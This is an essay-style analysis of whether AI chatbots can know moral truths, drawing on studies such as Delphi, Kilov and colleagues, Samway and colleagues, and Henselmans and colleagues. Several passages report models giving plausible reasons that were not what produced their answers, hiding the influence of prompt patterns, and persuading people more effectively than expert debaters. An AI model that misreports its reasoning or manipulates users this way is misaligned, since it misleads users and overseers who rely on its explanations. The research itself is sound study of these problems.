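Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point more than its rival wins about 73 per cent of the time. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers replace some human raters with another model that applies written principles.

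The formula depends on what raters prefer, not on what is true. If raters prefer the true answer about the car keys, training will reward it, but if they prefer a false answer to another question, training will reward that just as strongly. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters also approve of answers that mention human rights, universal principles and the avoidance of harm. A model would then learn this vocabulary whether or not the principles influenced its verdicts.

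A model can still be more accurate than the people who rate it. Suppose five raters judge a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time, so a model that always matched the majority would do better than any of the five. But this helps only with mistakes that the raters make independently. If all five grew up thinking that the suffering of foreigners hardly matters, the majority will make that mistake as well. A model that learned from the writings and ratings of slaveholders would have condoned slavery, and no test that the slaveholders set would have revealed the error.

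### Delphi

Delphi, an early system, clearly illustrates the difference between agreement and truth. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training this language model on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, which they had compiled from crowdsourced sources. Delphi's verdicts often changed sensibly when a few words changed. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

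The researchers tested Delphi on examples from the same collection that they had not used to train it. Its answers matched people's judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a leading general-purpose model of the period. Jiang and colleagues call the matching answers correct, but they also say that Delphi predicts people's ethical judgements. Its score would equal its moral accuracy only if those people were always right.

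Suppose that each of 1,000 questions has two possible answers, and that people are right about 800 of them. Delphi disagrees with people on 72 questions. If people are wrong about all 72, Delphi is right about 872 questions, and if they are right about all 72, it is right about only 728. Its accuracy could therefore be anything from 73 to 87 per cent, and nobody can narrow that range without knowing which moral answers are correct.

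*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with an example from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that multiplication always makes numbers bigger. The paper also cites Albrecht and colleagues (2022), who found that language models could outscore people on a set of ethical questions but would reverse their verdicts when somebody reworded a question without changing its moral content. Mira's examiner could have found these reversals without an answer key.

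Jiang and colleagues connect their project with Rawls's early procedure. But Rawls started from considered judgements, and crowdsourced judgements may not meet his standard. Delphi's training also has no step for revising judgements in light of principles, and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as only the bottom-up half of what is needed.

### Finding what matters in a case

A person has to notice the duties in a case before she can weigh them. Kilov and colleagues tested whether language models can notice what is morally important when nobody has pointed it out. In their first experiment, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and members of the public answered questions about 12 short stories from published research. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a model. Four of the six models did better than the public at identifying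 what mattered morally, and none did worse than the public on any of the five skills assessed.

Published stories make this task easy, because their writers leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "lie". The stories may also have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new stories with irrelevant details and without morally loaded language. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about as well.

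Kilov and colleagues estimated each model's performance with the same formula that developers use for raters' preferences, setting the public's score at zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second. At those scores, people would prefer its answer to the public's about 53 times in 100 for the published stories and 41 times in 100 for the new ones. The decline is real but moderate, and the experiments can't show whether it happened because the new stories were unfamiliar or because they were harder to interpret. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later models may do better.

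The judges were members of the public too, so their choices show which answers seemed better to them. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this, or perhaps the judges could not recognise when the philosophers' answers were better.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models. They used MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Its creators had asked models to discuss each dilemma freely and then checked how many of these points came up. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68 and 72 per cent on that test. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists themselves, as the philosophers had. The models' lists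 captured between 83.6 and 89 per cent of the points in the philosophers' lists.

This is a fairer comparison, because people who write a short answer also leave out things they know. But four much smaller models scored between 81 and 86 per cent on the list-writing task and below 60 per cent on free answers. Either listing considerations is easy or the model that marked the lists was generous. Zhu and Lazar also had other models rewrite the 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria that seemed too specific, which raised the average score for free answers from 71 to 89 per cent. Some of the original criteria may well have been too narrow, but looser criteria are also easier to satisfy.

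Ross would say that a system could list every prima facie duty in a case and still misjudge which is most pressing. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach verdicts for the right sort of reasons.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons that models give before and after a verdict. The researchers wrote 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and only one of two groups can survive. Each group had between one and five members, whose age, sex, fitness and social position varied. The researchers told models either to reason step by step and then choose, or to choose first and then explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight counted as consequentialist, such as saving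 the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating people equally or protecting the vulnerable.

For each set-up, the researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. The average difference was 0.05 when the reasoning came before the choice and 0.23 when the explanation came after it, which means that about 53 per cent and 62 per cent of the reasons, respectively, were consequentialist. On average, then, the earlier reasoning was almost evenly balanced. Samway and colleagues describe it as favouring duties, but it did so only in comparison with the later explanations.

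The order also affected what the models chose. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. So they gave more deontological reasons in the set-up where they saved more people. These results are compatible, because someone may save five people rather than one precisely because she thinks every life has equal value. Models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. The labels describe the reasons a model gives and are a poor guide to whether it adds up outcomes.

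If we treat these scores as shares of choices, at least 15 choices in 100 depended on when the explanation was requested. That timing can't affect whether the car should spare the larger group, so at least one of the two set-ups produced the wrong choice in each of those cases, and their average reliability was at most about 92 per cent.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) found a similar shift in newer models, most of which generate reasoning before the answer that users see. The study compared the type of argument in the reasoning with the type in the answer on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. Across eight models, arguments from consequences rose from about 8 per cent of the reasoning to about 16 per cent of the answers. For every model, the type of argument in the answer differed from the type in the reasoning on at least a fifth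 of the dilemmas. A single model labelled all the arguments, so some of these differences may be due to inconsistent labelling. But two studies with different designs have found that arguments from consequences are more common in models' justifications for a verdict than in the reasoning that leads to it. Anyone who read only the justifications would probably overestimate how consequentialist the reasoning was.

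Kasat and colleagues looked for a mismatch between the reasons models give and the choices they make. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. Another model then classified the answers using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models' reasons belonged to the top two stages 86 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 20 per cent for human adults. Overall, the reasons fitted the choices fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages.

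Kasat and colleagues suspect that tuning has taught models to sound morally mature, which they call "moral ventriloquism". The evidence for a mismatch between the models' reasons and their choices is not very strong, because Kohlberg used his stages to classify people's reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife, and people at any stage may support or oppose the theft. A high-stage reason for a supposedly low-stage choice therefore need not be a contradiction.

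Research outside ethics provides better evidence that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models then tended to choose (A) for the next question, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Kasat and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that newer models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often leave out what influenced their answers.

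The written reasoning can affect a model's choices, since Samway and colleagues changed those choices by asking for the reasoning first. They also found that reasons given before a choice predicted it better than reasons given afterwards. But the extra text may help partly by giving a model more steps of computation, so the change does not show that the listed reasons led to the choice. For some systems, outsiders can't compare the full reasoning with the choice. Henselmans and colleagues could not read GPT-5.4's reasoning because OpenAI encrypts it, and they had only summaries for two other models.

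### The facsimile problem

A model's moral answer does not show how the model reached it, just as a pupil's answer that 7 × 8 = 56 does not show whether the pupil worked it out or memorised it. Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues want researchers to find out whether models give appropriate answers because of morally relevant considerations, and they recommend tests designed to catch models that do not.

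One such test is to change a familiar case. Suppose Mira adds that the car has no engine and her friend only wants to sleep on the back seat. A system that had only learned to associate drink with car keys might still tell her to keep the keys. If a system tells her to hand them over, that is some evidence that it takes account of why the keys mattered, though it may have met a similar story in training.

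Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models by questioning their arguments. A model that argued from consequences, for instance, might have to say how likely those consequences were. In 18 per cent of the scored cases, the defence failed on at least one criterion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of these failures. Most failures came from hedging, and outright contradictions were rare. The researchers conclude that their results count against the strongest version of the facsimile hypothesis, which holds that a model that reproduces patterns will collapse under questioning. That seems fair, but people have written many good answers to critical questions, and a model could reproduce those patterns too. Similarly, Greene's Alice might ably defend her admiration for her tall boyfriend's wit even if his height caused that admiration.

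*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal processing of 14 models. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as the model processes a text. Yu, Yi and colleagues averaged these lists over stories about one moral concern, such as loyalty, and subtracted the average over contrasting stories. The difference is a direction that represents how the model's processing of loyalty differs from its processing of other things. The researchers found such directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

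They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In every model that had learned only to predict text, labelled posts tended to lie further along the matching direction than posts about ordinary social norms. Some differences were small, since the researchers report only that a labelled post ranked higher more than 55 times in 100, where chance would give 50. Tuning sharpened the existing distinction for care in a small Llama model and weakened all five distinctions in a small Qwen model.

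Freire and colleagues warn that researchers may be able to read information from a model's internal numbers even if the model makes no use of it. Yu and colleagues partly meet this worry by changing the numbers. If h is the list at some layer, they replaced it with

h + αv,

where α sets the strength and sign of the change. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire moved steadily in the expected direction. This shows that the directions can influence answers. It does not show that they produce a model's verdicts in ordinary use, or that the verdicts are true. A bigot can also tell questions of loyalty from questions of fairness.

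### A system that is usually right

Suppose that Mira's chatbot answers 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions. Of these, 900 closely resemble questions from its training, and it answers 864 of them (96 per cent) correctly. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and it answers 56 correctly, so its overall reliability is 92 per cent. Suppose also that learned patterns produce every verdict, and that a separate process then writes plausible reasons for the verdict, whatever it is.

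A chatbot can't know anything unless it has beliefs. A thermometer is nearly always right about the temperature, but it doesn't know the temperature because it has no beliefs. Freire and colleagues describe a dispute over whether language models are any different. Yildirim and Paul attribute "instrumental knowledge" to them, meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues reply that language models know nothing, and that speaking as if they did will mislead people about their limits.

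Daniel Dennett points out that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is often to treat it as wanting to protect its queen. As Freire and colleagues understand him, someone can talk like this without claiming that the program really has wants. There is also some evidence that models represent facts. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Altering this representation changed the model's predicted moves. This makes it harder to dismiss all talk of the model's beliefs, at least about the board.

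It is also difficult to attribute moral beliefs to a chatbot, because the same model can defend incompatible views. If Mira tells it to answer as Ross would, its verdict will be to keep the promise worth 1,000 units, and to break it if she tells it to answer as a utilitarian. A philosophy teacher can also argue for both views, but she has her own opinion when the class is over, and it is less clear that a chatbot does. It would be more natural to call the chatbot's verdict a belief if it stayed the same through every rewording and change of role.

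### What each position implies about its verdicts

Suppose the chatbot does have beliefs. On Goldman's account, whether a belief is knowledge depends on the process that caused it, so the reasons the chatbot writes afterwards make no difference. Its verdicts on familiar questions come from patterns that are right 96 times in 100, and they may well be knowledge. Its verdicts on unfamiliar questions are right only 56 times in 100, which is far too unreliable for knowledge. The generality problem arises again here, because the overall figure of 92 per cent would mislead anybody who applied it to an unfamiliar question.

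Setiya would also ask why the patterns are reliable. Training explains why the chatbot agrees with its raters, but this explains the chatbot's reliability only if the raters are usually right and something explains why they are. The chatbot can't have a better claim to knowledge in this respect than the people it learned from.

Williamson could compare the patterns to a recognitional capacity. But he also requires safety, and AI systems are unusually weak in this respect. Samway and colleagues cite evidence that changing spaces to line breaks in a prompt can significantly affect a model's response. If a stray line break would have reversed the verdict about the keys, that verdict could easily have been false, so it would not be safe, however ordinary the question seems to Mira.

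Singer would expect the chatbot to have learned people's reactions to the footbridge case. If evolution made those reactions unreliable, the chatbot's verdicts will be unreliable too, although the chatbot itself did not evolve. Greene would probably treat the chatbot's learned patterns as automatic settings and want explicit reasoning for unfamiliar questions. This chatbot can print a calculation, but it writes the calculation to fit a verdict it has already produced. Even if the calculation did produce the verdict, the values in it would still have come from training.

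A well-trained model might accurately summarise the moral convictions that Ross took as his data. But Ross thought that people see for themselves that promises matter morally. Audi bases this kind of knowledge on adequate understanding, and Huemer bases it on how things seem. If the model understands nothing and nothing seems true to it, its verdict that promises matter morally is at best a reliable sign of what people find evident.

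The chatbot can always give reasons for its verdicts, but the verdicts are not based on those reasons. Most internalists would therefore treat it like Arthur, who had good premises for his conclusion but believed it out of hope. A mild internalist might accept another basis for the verdicts, such as a record of past success, if the chatbot had access to such a record and its confidence depended on it.

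The sceptic's argument from disagreement applies wherever the raters disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of raters think some act permissible and 40 per cent think it wrong. A model rewarded for matching a single rater does best by answering "permissible" every time, so Mira may see a confident verdict and no sign of the dispute. McGrath would say that nobody, including the developers, can identify which raters are the experts. Street's challenge also applies to the chatbot, because it learns its verdicts from the raters and the challenge concerns all of people's evaluative beliefs, disputed or not.

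### Finding the unfamiliar cases

If the chatbot has knowledge on any of these positions, it has it only for familiar questions, so it matters which questions are familiar to it. People can't judge this by what is familiar to them. What to do with a drunken friend's keys is a familiar problem to Mira however she describes it, but an odd description may make it unfamiliar to the chatbot. Kilov and colleagues' second experiment used everyday situations described without the usual moral vocabulary.

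An examiner can at least test a chatbot's consistency more thoroughly than Mira's. He can ask it the same question in a thousand wordings, starting a new conversation each time so that it can't copy its earlier answers. If it gives one answer to 600 wordings and the opposite answer to 400, it is right at most 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. But if the raters shared a prejudice, the chatbot could give the same prejudiced answer to every wording, and this test would not detect it.

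### What a user can learn from it

Mira can learn the temperature from a thermometer, so she may be able to learn from a chatbot even if it has no beliefs. An externalist can say that she knows she should keep the keys if her way of forming that belief, including how she decides when to trust the chatbot, is reliable enough. If she believes all 1,000 of its verdicts, she is right 92 per cent of the time. If she recognises 80 of the 100 unfamiliar questions and ignores the chatbot's verdicts on those, she is right on roughly 875 of the other 920, or 95 per cent. She still won't gain knowledge from its verdicts on the 20 unfamiliar questions she failed to recognise.

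An internalist will ask what reason Mira has to trust the chatbot. If she believes it on the first day because it sounds confident, she has no more reason to trust it than Roxanne has to trust her fuel gauge. After a year she may have noticed that it usually agrees with her own firm judgements and with those of people she respects. People come to trust a wise adviser for similar reasons, and the chatbot could have failed this test. But if it learned from people much like Mira and her friends, it will share many of their mistakes, and its agreement with them will make it look more reliable than it is. Asking a second chatbot may not help much, since its developers probably trained it on similar text and with similar raters.

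The chatbot's reasons can be useful to Mira even though they did not produce its verdict. If it points out that her friend made her promise for his own benefit, and that driving drunk would not benefit him, she can see for herself that this is a good argument. She would then know from the argument that she should keep the keys, regardless of where it came from.

She has to be careful, however, because this chatbot writes plausible reasons for its false verdicts too. Suppose that on unfamiliar questions she finds its reasons convincing 90 per cent of the time when the verdict is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false. When they convince her, the chance that the verdict is true is

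(0.56 × 0.9) ÷ (0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.8) ≈ 0.59.

Reading the reasons has made her only three percentage points more likely to be right, though it may have made her feel much surer. The danger is realistic, since AI systems persuaded people more effectively than expert human debaters did in experiments that Henselmans and colleagues cite.

Mira can do better by checking the parts of the argument that don't depend on the chatbot. She can see whether her friend is drunk and ask him whether somebody else is driving. In the same way, she can't check the claim that his safety matters more than her promise, so for that she has to rely on her own judgement or someone else's.
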